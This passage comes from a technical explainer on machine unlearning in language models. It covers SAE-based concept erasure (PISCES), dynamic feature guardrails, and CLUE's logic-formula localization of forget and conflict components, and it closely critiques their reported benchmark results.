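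Their test on a random 10% of the images is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' second warning. After ESC, a network still classified 100% of the forget images correctly, compared with 95.6% for a retrained network.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The directions in a projection edit are statistical summaries and may mix several ideas. The sparse autoencoder behind PISCES tries to separate them by writing an activation vector h as

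h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present in h. Together they make up a *feature*. The autoencoder often has 16,000 or more features, far more than h has dimensions. Its training rewards an accurate sum but penalizes every fᵢ that is not zero, so only a few features are active at once. Many features match something recognizable, such as baseball.

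PISCES, which Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced, uses these features to edit weights. Because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its second matrix's columns, an autoencoder trained on such outputs can split up the columns themselves. The edit has three steps:

1. Multiply each feature's direction by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. Keep the features whose tokens clearly belong to the concept, after a check by hand.
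2. Select the columns in which such a feature is strong, meaning at least a fraction τ of its highest value in any column.
3. In those columns, set the feature to −μ times its highest value, and rebuild the column from its features.

Suppose a column equals 3 × (pottery) + 2 × (guns), and the highest value of the gun feature in any column is 4. With τ = 0.3, the threshold is 1.2, so PISCES edits this column. With μ = 0.5, the column becomes 3 × (pottery) − 2 × (guns). The neuron still adds the pottery feature but now subtracts the gun feature. Rebuilding a column introduces a small error, so PISCES leaves the other columns unchanged.

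This method works on whole concepts, so it is poorly suited to removing a single fact. Removing a Tromsø feature would damage what the model knows about the city, while Paulsen wants to remove only the city's connection to her.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each concept they asked 50 open questions, and another language model graded the answers. Besides RMU and the formula edits, they tested ELM, which trains a small addition to the weights. All figures are percentages of the original model's score. The last column shows the scores after they trained the edited models on text about the concept that did not contain the answers.

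| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
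| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did badly, probably because removing a concept with them requires listing every fact about it. PISCES had the best average in every column, but on Llama its lead over RMU was well within the margin of error before retraining. Its clearest advantage on that model was resistance to relearning, yet retraining still raised accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4% of the original. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, or easy to rebuild from what remained. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it also destroyed over 40% of the model's general knowledge.

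The results depend on the autoencoder. PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. Removing concepts that required editing many features also tended to damage general knowledge more. With an autoencoder already trained, removing ten concepts from Gemma took about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for RMU. The PISCES figure excludes the considerable computation needed to train the autoencoder.

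### Switching features off only when needed

Other methods use the same features without changing any weights. An early one suppressed the chosen features wherever they became active, which also harmed unrelated answers. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first check whether the prompt as a whole concerns the forbidden subject.

Their *dynamic guardrail* picks features, typically about 20, that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For each prompt, it computes the share of tokens that activate at least one of them. If this share is above a threshold, the guardrail sets all the chosen features to a large negative number at every token. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of this share on retained texts, so about one retained text in twenty would still trigger the guardrail.

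Muhamed and colleagues tested the guardrail on the 2-billion-weight Gemma model. They used only hazardous-biology questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the four options. The guardrail reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reduced it to 50.0%. With the guardrail, accuracy on general-knowledge questions chosen in the same way was 99.3%. But those questions covered history, geography, computer science and aging, so they could not show whether the guardrail also blocks harmless questions about subjects such as virology.

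A second test, on the MUSE books, used forget and retain sets that were much more alike. The model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan encyclopedia. Its score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score for knowledge of the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The guardrail was less effective against word-for-word recall of the novels, which fell only from 15.8 to 8.7.

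Muhamed and colleagues also trained the models on the hazardous-biology test questions. RMU's effect soon disappeared. Accuracy rose only gradually with the guardrail applied to the retrained original model, and stayed near 25% through ten passes over the questions with the guardrail added to the RMU model. These tests cover only attackers who must use the model through a service that keeps the guardrail running. The weights still contain the knowledge, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the guardrail.

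## Writing two circuits as one logic formula

A component that helps a model answer "Tromsø" may also support answers that should stay the same. A separate score for each component cannot show which combination of changes would remove the one and preserve the others. CLUE treats the choice as a logic problem. Chen and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Find a *forget circuit* that reproduces the model's original answers to the forget set, and a *retain circuit* that does the same for the retain set.
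2. Label the connections in each circuit as logic gates, according to how each component combines its inputs.
3. Translate the gates into a single formula. Each component becomes a variable, with the value 1 if the component should stay as it is and 0 if it should change.
4. Require the forget circuit's output to be 0 and the retain circuit's output to be 1. Then run a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist.
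5. Train the components whose value is 0, followed by those for which no value works.

### Gates inside a circuit

The gates come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team. It describes three ways a component can depend on its inputs. An *AND gate* needs all its inputs. An *OR gate* needs only one, so the others act as backups. In an *ADDER gate*, each input adds its own share to a total.

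All three gates could help produce the answer about Edith Paulsen's birthplace. A component that responds only when the prompt contains both her name and a question about a birthplace is an AND gate. If either of two attention heads can copy the city to the end of the sentence, the component that reads from them is an OR gate. If five MLP layers each supply a fifth of the signal for "Tromsø", the component that reads the total is an ADDER.

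Chen and colleagues built a tiny network to show the difference. Each of its two attention heads sends the number 1 to a function m, except in the ADDER version, where the second head sends 1.5. Let x be the sum of the two numbers, and let ReLU(t) equal t when t is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Heads switched on | AND: m = ReLU(x − 1) | OR: m = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | ADDER: m = ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
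| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Every version adds its inputs, and only the function applied to the sum differs. A real transformer works the same way, since its components take a running total as input. A gate label therefore describes how a component behaves on the prompts tested, and the component may behave differently on others.

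### Corrupting one input and restoring one input

The table also suggests a way to identify a gate by switching its heads on or off and observing its output. If both heads are on and one is switched off, the AND gate's output falls from 1 to 0, the OR gate's stays at 1, and the ADDER's falls from 2.5 to 1 or 1.5. If both heads are off and one is switched on, the AND gate's output stays at 0, the OR gate's rises to 1, and the ADDER's rises to 1 or 1.5.

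In a language model, switching an input off means replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt, and switching it on means restoring the normal activation. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described how AND and OR gates respond differently to these two kinds of patching.

| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No effect |
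| OR | No effect | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes | Output changes |

To apply the test to a whole model, Chen and colleagues run circuit discovery twice. The corrupting search looks for the edges that must keep their normal activations if the model is to go on giving its normal answer. The restoring search looks for the edges that must stay corrupted if the model is to go on giving its answer to the corrupted prompt. Edges found only by the corrupting search get the label AND, edges found only by the restoring search get OR, and edges found by both get ADDER. The full circuit comes from minimizing the sum of two differences:

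D( p_G(y|x) ‖ p_C(y|x, x̃) ) + D( p_G(ỹ|x̃) ‖ p_C(ỹ|x̃, x) )

Here x is the normal prompt, x̃ is the corrupted one, and y and ỹ are the model's answers to them. As before, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and D measures how far apart their output probabilities are.

Most methods of circuit discovery run only the corrupting search. When two heads can each supply "Tromsø", the smallest faithful circuit then keeps one and omits its backup, which makes it a poor guide for unlearning. Such a circuit lacks *completeness*, which Chen and colleagues measure by removing the circuit from the model and recording how much the output changes. In their comparison of equal-sized circuits on three simple tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits found by the combined search changed the output more than removing those found by the corrupting search alone, though both kinds were about equally faithful.

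They also checked the labels on one of these tasks, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing two inputs of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input of an OR gate did very little damage, and removing two inputs of an ADDER did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit earlier work on what each head does in this task. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and OR gates joined heads with the same function.

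The labels are still less reliable than the toy network suggests. If the corrupting search returns many more edges than the restoring search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues compared a corrupting circuit of 100 edges with restoring circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the fewest such errors when the sizes were about equal, so they use circuits of equal size. But two circuits of equal size always yield as many AND edges as OR edges, because removing the shared edges leaves the same number in each. The method would therefore give equal numbers even for a network made mostly of AND gates.

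Their own analysis of the searches implies a further error. At an AND gate, a restoring search that learns a mask over the edges usually keeps one input instead of none, because keeping one input corrupted is enough to hold the output at 0. That input then appears in both circuits and gets the label ADDER, while the other input gets AND. Edge pruning, which CLUE uses to build its circuits, is a search of this type. Gradient-based estimates avoid the problem because they find neither input.

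Some gates fit none of the three labels. The conference version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* acknowledges that the method cannot identify an XOR gate, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Changing one input of an XOR gate always changes its output, so this test would mislabel it as an ADDER.

### From gates to clauses

SAT solvers usually take formulas in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. Write ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". CLUE converts each gate with the Tseitin transformation, a standard method that gives a gate's output its own variable and adds clauses tying it to the inputs. For a gate with inputs A and B and output C, the clauses are:

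C = A AND B: (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)

C = A OR B: (A ∨ B ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ C)

Each clause is equivalent to an "if" statement. In the AND gate, (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) means that if A and B are both 1, C must be 1. Together, (A ∨ ¬C) and (B ∨ ¬C) mean that if C is 1, A and B must both be 1. A gate with n inputs needs n + 1 clauses, so the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit.

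Let Φ_f be all the clauses from the forget circuit and Φ_r all those from the retain circuit, with outputs F and R. The joint formula is

Φ = Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬F ∧ R

The last two terms express the goal of unlearning, which is for the forget circuit to stop working and the retain circuit to keep working. Either half is easy to satisfy alone, by setting every component to 0 to switch off the forget circuit or to 1 to preserve the retain circuit. The difficulty comes from components in both circuits, because each has a single variable that must take the same value in Φ_f and Φ_r.

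### One formula with a solution and one without

Suppose that component A recognizes Paulsen's name, B recognizes questions about birthplaces, and C recognizes the names of other people. The model needs A and B to answer "Tromsø", and it needs B and C to give other people's birthplaces. Then F = A AND B, R = B AND C, and the joint formula is

(¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ F) ∧ (A ∨ ¬F) ∧ (B ∨ ¬F) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ R) ∧ (B ∨ ¬R) ∧ (C ∨ ¬R) ∧ ¬F ∧ R

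A lecture from the University of Washington shows how a solver works through such a list. It looks for clauses that can be true in only one remaining way, fills in the values they force, and guesses a value when nothing is forced. Here it never has to guess:

1. The last two clauses force F = 0 and R = 1.
2. With R = 1, the clauses (B ∨ ¬R) and (C ∨ ¬R) force B = 1 and C = 1.
3. With B = 1 and F = 0, the clause (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ F) forces A = 0.

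The only values that satisfy every clause are A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1. The trainer should change the component that recognizes Paulsen and leave the other two alone.

Now suppose A and B can each supply "Tromsø" without the other, so that F = A OR B. The first three clauses become (A ∨ B ∨ ¬F) ∧ (¬A ∨ F) ∧ (¬B ∨ F). With F = 0, they require A and B to be 0, but R = 1 still requires B and C to be 1. B cannot be both, so the formula has no solution. Chen and colleagues use this example to define a conflict component. B is one because it must change for the forgetting but stay the same for the retention. A is still a forget component, and C can still stay as it is.

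An ordinary SAT solver would report only that the second formula has no solution, without naming B. CLUE uses a more advanced version of the procedure, conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a clause after each contradiction to rule out the choices that caused it. This makes the search faster but does not by itself identify the conflict components. Chen and colleagues ask for values that leave as few conflict components as possible, but give no algorithm for finding those values. One way would be to give each shared component two copies, one per circuit, and look for values that make the fewest pairs disagree. In the example, only B's two copies would disagree.

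CLUE ends up with three groups of components:

| Group | Value in the solution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, or absent from both circuits | None |
| Forget | 0 | Forget loss |
| Conflict | No consistent value | Forget and retain losses |

### What happens to the ADDER gates

An ADDER's output can take several values, but a variable in the formula can only be 0 or 1. CLUE therefore replaces each ADDER with an OR gate in the forget circuit and an AND gate in the retain circuit. In the forget circuit, the total reaches zero only if every contribution is removed, just as an OR gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 0. In the retain circuit, the total stays at its maximum only if every contribution is preserved, which matches an AND gate.

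This argument proves that values satisfying the formula would switch the forget ADDER off completely and leave the retain ADDER intact. Chen and colleagues present it as proof that the replacement does not affect unlearning, but that would require every edit that would work to satisfy the formula, and some clearly do not.

The five MLP layers together put "Tromsø" 4 points ahead of "Bergen". Removing four of them still leaves "Tromsø" 0.8 ahead, so the rule that all five must change is reasonable. If five layers supply another potter's birthplace in the same way, removing one would still leave the correct answer 3.2 points ahead, but the formula doesn't allow it.

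The replacement also inflates the number of conflicts. If B contributes to an ADDER in each circuit, the formula treats it as part of an OR gate in the first and an AND gate in the second, as in the example without a solution. B becomes a conflict component whether it supplies 1% of each total or 99%. If the two circuits contain the same ADDER, the formula requires its output C to equal both A OR B and A AND B. This is possible only when A, B and C have the same value, but nothing in how the network works imposes that restriction.

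These losses matter because ADDERs appear to be common. When Chen and colleagues applied edge pruning to GPT-2 small, they found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges, and ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output. Edge pruning is biased toward ADDER edges because it scores each edge by its individual effect, and the inputs of an AND gate share a single effect. If the larger models in the unlearning tests are similar, most of the connections in the formula are approximations. This may be one reason why conflict components outnumbered forget components by at least two to one in the tests on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

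### What a "neuron" is in CLUE

Chen and colleagues say that CLUE sorts "neurons", but its variables are the nodes of the circuit graph. Each node is an MLP layer or the query, key or value matrix of an attention head, so it is much larger than the single MLP neurons that DEPN and NeuMuter act on. Chen and colleagues write "nodes (neurons)" in the abstract of the version they published in 2026, and often only "nodes" in their conference slides.

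The masks used for training confirm this. For Zephyr-7B, one of the two models tested, Chen and colleagues list 224 weight matrices, with four in attention and three in the MLP for each of the 32 layers. They calculate the share of trained weights by averaging the percentage changed in each matrix, so a mask can evidently cover part of a matrix, presumably the part that belongs to one head. The query matrix of a single layer has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million.

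Some conflicts may appear only because the components are this large. Suppose a few hundred neurons in one MLP layer help supply Paulsen's birthplace and a different few hundred help supply everyone else's. No single neuron would be in conflict, but CLUE has one variable for the whole layer and would mark it as a conflict component. Nearly every MLP layer in the tests contained a conflict, and CLUE trained between 55% and 58% of the weights. A formula with one variable per neuron would be more precise, but finding circuits at that level takes far more computation.

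### Training in two stages

The solver's values determine which weights to train and which loss to use. Let M_f be a mask that is 1 for every weight in a forget component and 0 for all others, and define M_c the same way for conflict components. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and θ₀ stands for the weights that a stage leaves fixed.

The first stage trains only the forget components, with only the forget loss:

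minimize over θ_f: average of ℓ_f over the forget set, with weights M_f ⊙ θ_f + (1 − M_f) ⊙ θ₀

The second stage trains only the conflict components, with both losses:

minimize over θ_c: (average of ℓ_f over the forget set) + λ · (average of ℓ_r over the retain set), with weights M_c ⊙ θ_c + (1 − M_c) ⊙ θ₀

In Chen and colleagues' paper, the equation for the second stage has M_f in place of M_c, and the line below it describes θ_c as the weights of the forget components. Implemented as printed, the method would train the forget components twice and never train the conflict components. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text says that the second stage trains the conflict components, and a separate experiment tests the method without the conflict mask.

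The main tests use preference optimization as the forget loss, with refusals as the replacement answers. The first stage makes one pass over the data and the second makes five, with λ = 1. Most of the training therefore goes to the components for which the formula has no solution.

Training these components makes sense even though no value in the formula works for them. The formula can only keep a component or disable it, whereas training can move its weights anywhere in between. Some of those settings may suppress "Tromsø" and still give other people's birthplaces correctly. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a direction harmless to the retained answers nearly always exists.

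For the same reason, solving the formula doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. During circuit discovery, a value of 0 means that a corrupted activation replaces the component's normal one. During training, it means that the forget loss may change the component's weights. The component stays active throughout, and it may learn to trigger a refusal while still passing on the city. A value of 1 keeps a component's weights fixed but doesn't guarantee that it will behave as before, because its input will change if an earlier component does.

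### Where the encoding can mislead

A formula can have many solutions. Chen and colleagues give the example of F = A AND B with R = A OR B. Changing A and keeping B satisfies the formula, and so does changing B and keeping A. They regard both solutions as correct, but one component may contribute much more than the other to the model's other outputs. With twenty independent pairs like this, there would be about a million solutions, and a solver normally stops at the first one it finds. The paper describes components with the value 0 as ones that must change, which is true only if they are 0 in every solution. One could check this for A by fixing A = 1 and running the solver again. If no solution remains, A must change.

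The choice of conflict components can be just as arbitrary. If F = A OR B and R = A OR B, forgetting requires changing both A and B, but retention requires keeping only one of them. The minimum number of conflict components is therefore one, which can be either A or B.

In the example with A AND B and A OR B, the gates are binary, so the formula counts the retained output as fully preserved after A changes because B is still there. Real backups make up for only part of the loss. A is a forget component in this solution, so the first stage trains it without any retain loss to limit the damage. The second stage can repair the damage only through conflict components.

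A more basic problem is that the same variable represents both whether a component's weights should change and whether its signal survives. Suppose a later component M combines A and B to produce "Tromsø", so that M = A AND B and F = M. The retain set now covers Paulsen's pottery as well as other people's birthplaces, so both A and B must stay. The simplest edit is to change M alone. But the clauses for M require M to be 1 when A and B are 1, which makes F = 1 and leaves the formula without a solution, so CLUE would have to report a conflict where none exists. Separate variables for the edit and the signal would avoid this. M's signal would then survive only if A and B survive and M is left unedited.

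Even a perfect encoding would depend on the circuits it starts from. If the forget circuit is missing an edge, the unwanted answer can remain. If the retain circuit is missing an edge, a component that the retained answers need can end up in the forget group. Larger circuits miss fewer edges, but they share more components and so produce more conflicts.

The circuits also depend on the random seed used for the search. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning repeatedly on the task with Mary and John, looking for circuits of 1,000 edges. On average, two circuits from the corrupting search differed in about 90 more edges than two circuits from the combined search. The combined search is therefore more stable, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its edges still change from run to run. Those changes may also move a component from one group to another.

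Finally, CLUE finds its circuits once, before any training, but training alters them. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. By the time the second stage begins, the first has changed every forget component, so some of the remaining labels may no longer be correct.

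## How well the logic-based method forgets and retains

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on three forget sets. Two are the multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and biology from the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The third, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains inappropriate prompts that the model should stop answering with toxic text. They used Zephyr-7B for the WMDP sets and LLaMA2-7B for PKU-SafeRLHF.

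They paired each forget set with four narrow retain tasks in turn:

- Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to
- SST-2, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative
- RTE, deciding whether one text follows from another
- Bool, evaluating expressions such as "(True AND True) OR False"

The experiments cover twelve combinations, each run five times. They exclude TOFU because a model must first train on the benchmark's invented authors, and that training would itself change the circuits.

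Of the seven baselines, gradient ascent, NPO and preference optimization (PO) train every weight, while MEMIT, PCGU, DEPN and WAGLE choose which weights to change. Chen and colleagues' versions of MEMIT and DEPN changed about three quarters of the weights, although the original DEPN switched off 200 neurons and the original MEMIT edited one matrix in each of a few layers. Chen and colleagues apparently borrowed only each method's way of choosing weights, then trained those weights. WAGLE may also be at a disadvantage, because the CLUE paper does not give a value for γ, the constant that Jia and colleagues chose separately for each task.

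The next table shows the results for WMDP cybersecurity with SST-2 as the retain task. General utility is the average of twelve standard tests.

| Method | Weights changed | Forget efficacy | Retain utility | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.445 | 0.727 | 0.624 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| NPO | 100% | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.336 |
| PO | 100% | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
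| MEMIT | 76% | 0.673 | 0.567 | 0.359 |
| PCGU | 87% | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.362 |
| DEPN | 79% | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.379 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

CLUE had the best retain utility and general utility in all twelve combinations and the best forget efficacy in ten. Its average lead over WAGLE was 0.14 for retain utility, but only about 0.02 for each of the other two scores.

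### What the scores mean

Forget efficacy is one minus accuracy, so guessing among four options scores 0.75. After CLUE, the model answered 26.7% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 29.2% after WAGLE and 55.5% originally. Both methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for any method to do better. The biology questions were harder to forget. After CLUE, the model still answered 38% to 41% of them correctly with three of the four retain tasks.

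Retain utility rose from the original 0.727 to 0.910. Perfect retention would have left the score unchanged, so the model must have learned the task during unlearning, when the retain loss trains it on correct SST-2 answers for five passes. The score therefore combines how well CLUE preserved an ability with how well it taught the task.

The model may also have learned the retain task only narrowly. With Winogrande as the retain task, it scored 99.2% on Chen and colleagues' own Winogrande test but only 61.0% on another version of Winogrande among the twelve general tests, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on SST-2 instead scored 66.2% on that version. Training on Winogrande evidently taught the model one question format and did little for the underlying skill.

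General utility fell sharply, from 0.624 to 0.388. On the nine of twelve tests that have a fixed number of options, CLUE averaged 0.43, while guessing would average about 0.36. Every baseline did similarly or worse, so the cause is probably the narrow retain set that all the methods shared, which did nothing to preserve abilities other than sentiment judgment.

This loss makes the forgetting harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject will also fail the cybersecurity questions. The next table compares accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, whose questions also have four options.

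| Retain task | Cybersecurity, CLUE | MMLU, CLUE | Cybersecurity, WAGLE | MMLU, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 30.3% | 41.0% | 29.8% | 33.4% |
| SST-2 | 26.7% | 23.9% | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| RTE | 25.6% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 37.8% |
| Bool | 27.6% | 37.1% | 27.9% | 26.9% |

With SST-2 as the retain task, CLUE reduced both cybersecurity and general knowledge to the level of guessing, so there is no sign that it removed cybersecurity in particular. The result was much better with RTE, where the model did no better than guessing on cybersecurity but stayed 15 points above guessing on general knowledge. CLUE was more selective than WAGLE with every retain task except SST-2.

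None of the retain tasks involves computers or biology, so the experiments don't test the hardest part of retention, which is keeping harmless knowledge closely related to the forgotten subject. If the model had been made to forget Edith Paulsen, this would be like checking that it can still judge film reviews without asking it about other potters from Norway.

### Other measures of forgetting

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a reference text the model still reproduces in order. On the cybersecurity set, with SST-2 as the retain task, this share fell from 98% to 53% with CLUE and to 64% with WAGLE. Both figures are high for models that were supposed to have learned to refuse.

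Another test was a membership inference attack, which uses a model's token probabilities to guess whether the model was trained on a text. Chen and colleagues treat a higher score as better because it means the forget data look less like training data. CLUE scored 0.77, WAGLE 0.69 and the original model 0.44. Chen and colleagues report that CLUE consistently outperforms existing methods, but gradient ascent and NPO scored higher in all twelve combinations, usually above 0.9. A higher score is also not clearly better. If the comparison texts are similar to the forget set, a model that had never seen either should score about 0.5, so 0.77 would suggest excessive forgetting, as did gradient difference's poor privacy score in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues.

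Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a relearning test or a probe. CLUE trains the model to refuse, and a refusal can hide knowledge still in the weights, so these results don't show how much knowledge CLUE removed.

### Which parts of CLUE make a difference

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter, again with cybersecurity and SST-2. The table gives the difference from CLUE's normal scores after each change.

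| Change | Forget efficacy | Retain utility | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the stage that trains forget components | −0.045 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
| Train every weight in the second stage | −0.005 | −0.264 | −0.053 |
| Train conflict components first, forget components last | −0.024 | −0.192 | −0.019 |
| Use NPO in both stages | −0.009 | −0.093 | −0.007 |
| Use gradient ascent in both stages | −0.021 | −0.529 | −0.026 |

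Without the conflict mask, the second stage trained every weight and retain utility fell to 0.646. This is almost the same as the 0.632 from ordinary PO, so most of CLUE's advantage over PO comes from freezing weights in the second stage. The experiment doesn't show whether it matters which weights CLUE freezes, because Chen and colleagues didn't test training a random selection of weights of the same size.

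One experiment compared CLUE with other localization methods while changing the same share of the weights, from 10% to 90%. CLUE performed best at every share, so its advantage over those methods does not come only from changing fewer weights. Forgetting improved as the share grew, while the utility scores rose and fell irregularly.

Reversing the order of the stages, so that the forget components are trained last, lowered retain utility by 0.192. This casts doubt on CLUE's labels, which imply that the retained answers do not depend on the forget components and that the reversal should therefore do little harm. The forget components evidently do affect the retained answers, and in the normal order the second stage repairs the damage.

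The choice of loss matters more in the second stage, which is much longer than the first. Replacing PO with gradient ascent only in the second stage lowered retain utility by 0.191, compared with 0.067 when it was replaced only in the first.

### More retain tasks and larger circuits

A company that edits a chatbot has many abilities to preserve, so Chen and colleagues tested sets of one to ten retain tasks, drawn at random from a list of twelve, with twenty draws for each set size. Forget efficacy on the cybersecurity questions fell as they added tasks, which they attribute to a growing number of conflict components. General utility rose, and with seven tasks it reached the level they got by using MMLU as the retain set.

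With MMLU as the retain set, CLUE still forgot more than WAGLE, but its utility was about the same. CLUE's large lead in retain utility therefore seems to depend on a narrow retain task, which produces a clear circuit. MMLU mixes many subjects and skills, so its circuit is less specific.

Chen and colleagues also varied sparsity from 0.2 to 0.95 and found that circuits with more edges matched the full model's outputs more closely and led to higher forget efficacy. Their conference slides put the best range at a sparsity of about 0.7, which presumably means keeping 30% of the edges. The researchers attribute the better forgetting to the denser circuits' greater faithfulness to the full model. But a denser circuit also tends to contain more components, which gives CLUE more weights to train, and that alone could improve forgetting.

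In a second localization after unlearning, conflict components for cybersecurity and SST-2 had fallen from 44% to 28% of all components, and forget components had risen from 4% to 9%. With Bool as the retain task, conflict components fell from 44% to 16%. These changes are larger than the variation between runs, which was below two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training moved the two circuits apart, but the lower overlap may have a simpler explanation. Circuit discovery identifies the components behind the model's current outputs, so the second forget circuit presumably produces the refusals and guesses that replaced the old answers. That circuit could overlap less with the retain circuit even if the components that stored the hazardous knowledge had hardly changed.

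### Three measures of how a circuit changes

*Navigating by Old Maps* tests whether circuits found before training, like CLUE's, remain a good guide during training. In most experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task while also training it on a second task that it should preserve. They defined three measures.

*Circuit distance* measures how far the effects of a circuit's edges have moved. Let I(e) be the size of the change in the model's output scores when researchers patch edge e. For weights θ before training and θ′ after it,

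circuit distance = sum over all edges of |I(e) under θ − I(e) under θ′|

Chen and colleagues then scale the distance to make tasks comparable. Suppose one edge has an effect of 3 on the answer "Tromsø" and another has none. If training changes these effects to 1 and 2, the distance before scaling is 2 + 2 = 4. The model may still give the same answer, but someone who edits only the first edge will now miss most of the effect.

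*Circuit stability* measures how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The researchers draw two random samples, each containing a fifth of the task's data, and find a circuit from each. They rank each circuit's edges by effect and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

*Circuit conflict* combines the two tasks' circuits in a formula like CLUE's and counts the clauses in its *unsatisfiable core*, a set of clauses that cannot all be true together. In the earlier example with F = A OR B and R = B AND C, the core is

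¬F, (¬B ∨ F), R, (B ∨ ¬R)

because the first two clauses require B = 0 and the last two require B = 1. The conflict is therefore 4. This is a rough measure. The definition asks for the smallest core, which would still have four clauses if the circuits contained ten separate contradictions of this kind. The printed formula also omits the requirement that one circuit's output be 0. Without it, setting every component to 1 satisfies every clause, and there is no conflict to count.

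### Circuits move even when there is little to learn

Chen and colleagues tracked these measures through ten passes of fine-tuning. The next table shows four tasks they taught to Mistral-7B, with OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, as the task to preserve. The induction task is to continue a repeated pattern, while FEVER and zsRE test knowledge of facts. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
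|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The distances alone are weak evidence for the paper's finding that attention circuits change much more than MLP circuits. The distance is defined as a sum over edges, and only about 64 of the model's roughly 4,000 components are MLP matrices, so attention could have a larger total simply because it has more edges. The stability scores do not have this problem, and they are also higher for MLP layers.

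Comparing tasks also avoids the problem. Both the attention and MLP parts of the circuits moved less for the factual tasks than for the two skills. The induction circuit used 75% of the attention components and 6% of the MLP components, while the zsRE circuit used 37% and 56%.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found a related pattern on three mathematical tasks. The edges of a circuit changed two to three times as much as its nodes, and the changes became smaller as training continued. CLUE trains nodes but uses edges to decide which gates connect them, so its list of important components may stay accurate for longer than the AND and OR labels that group them.

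Training changed the model's circuits even when it already knew the task. Chen and colleagues selected 500 questions from each of three tasks, using only questions that the model answered correctly before training. The attention distances were still between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks that the model initially did badly on. Some of this change may be noise, since they do not report the distance between two circuits found separately in the same unchanged model.

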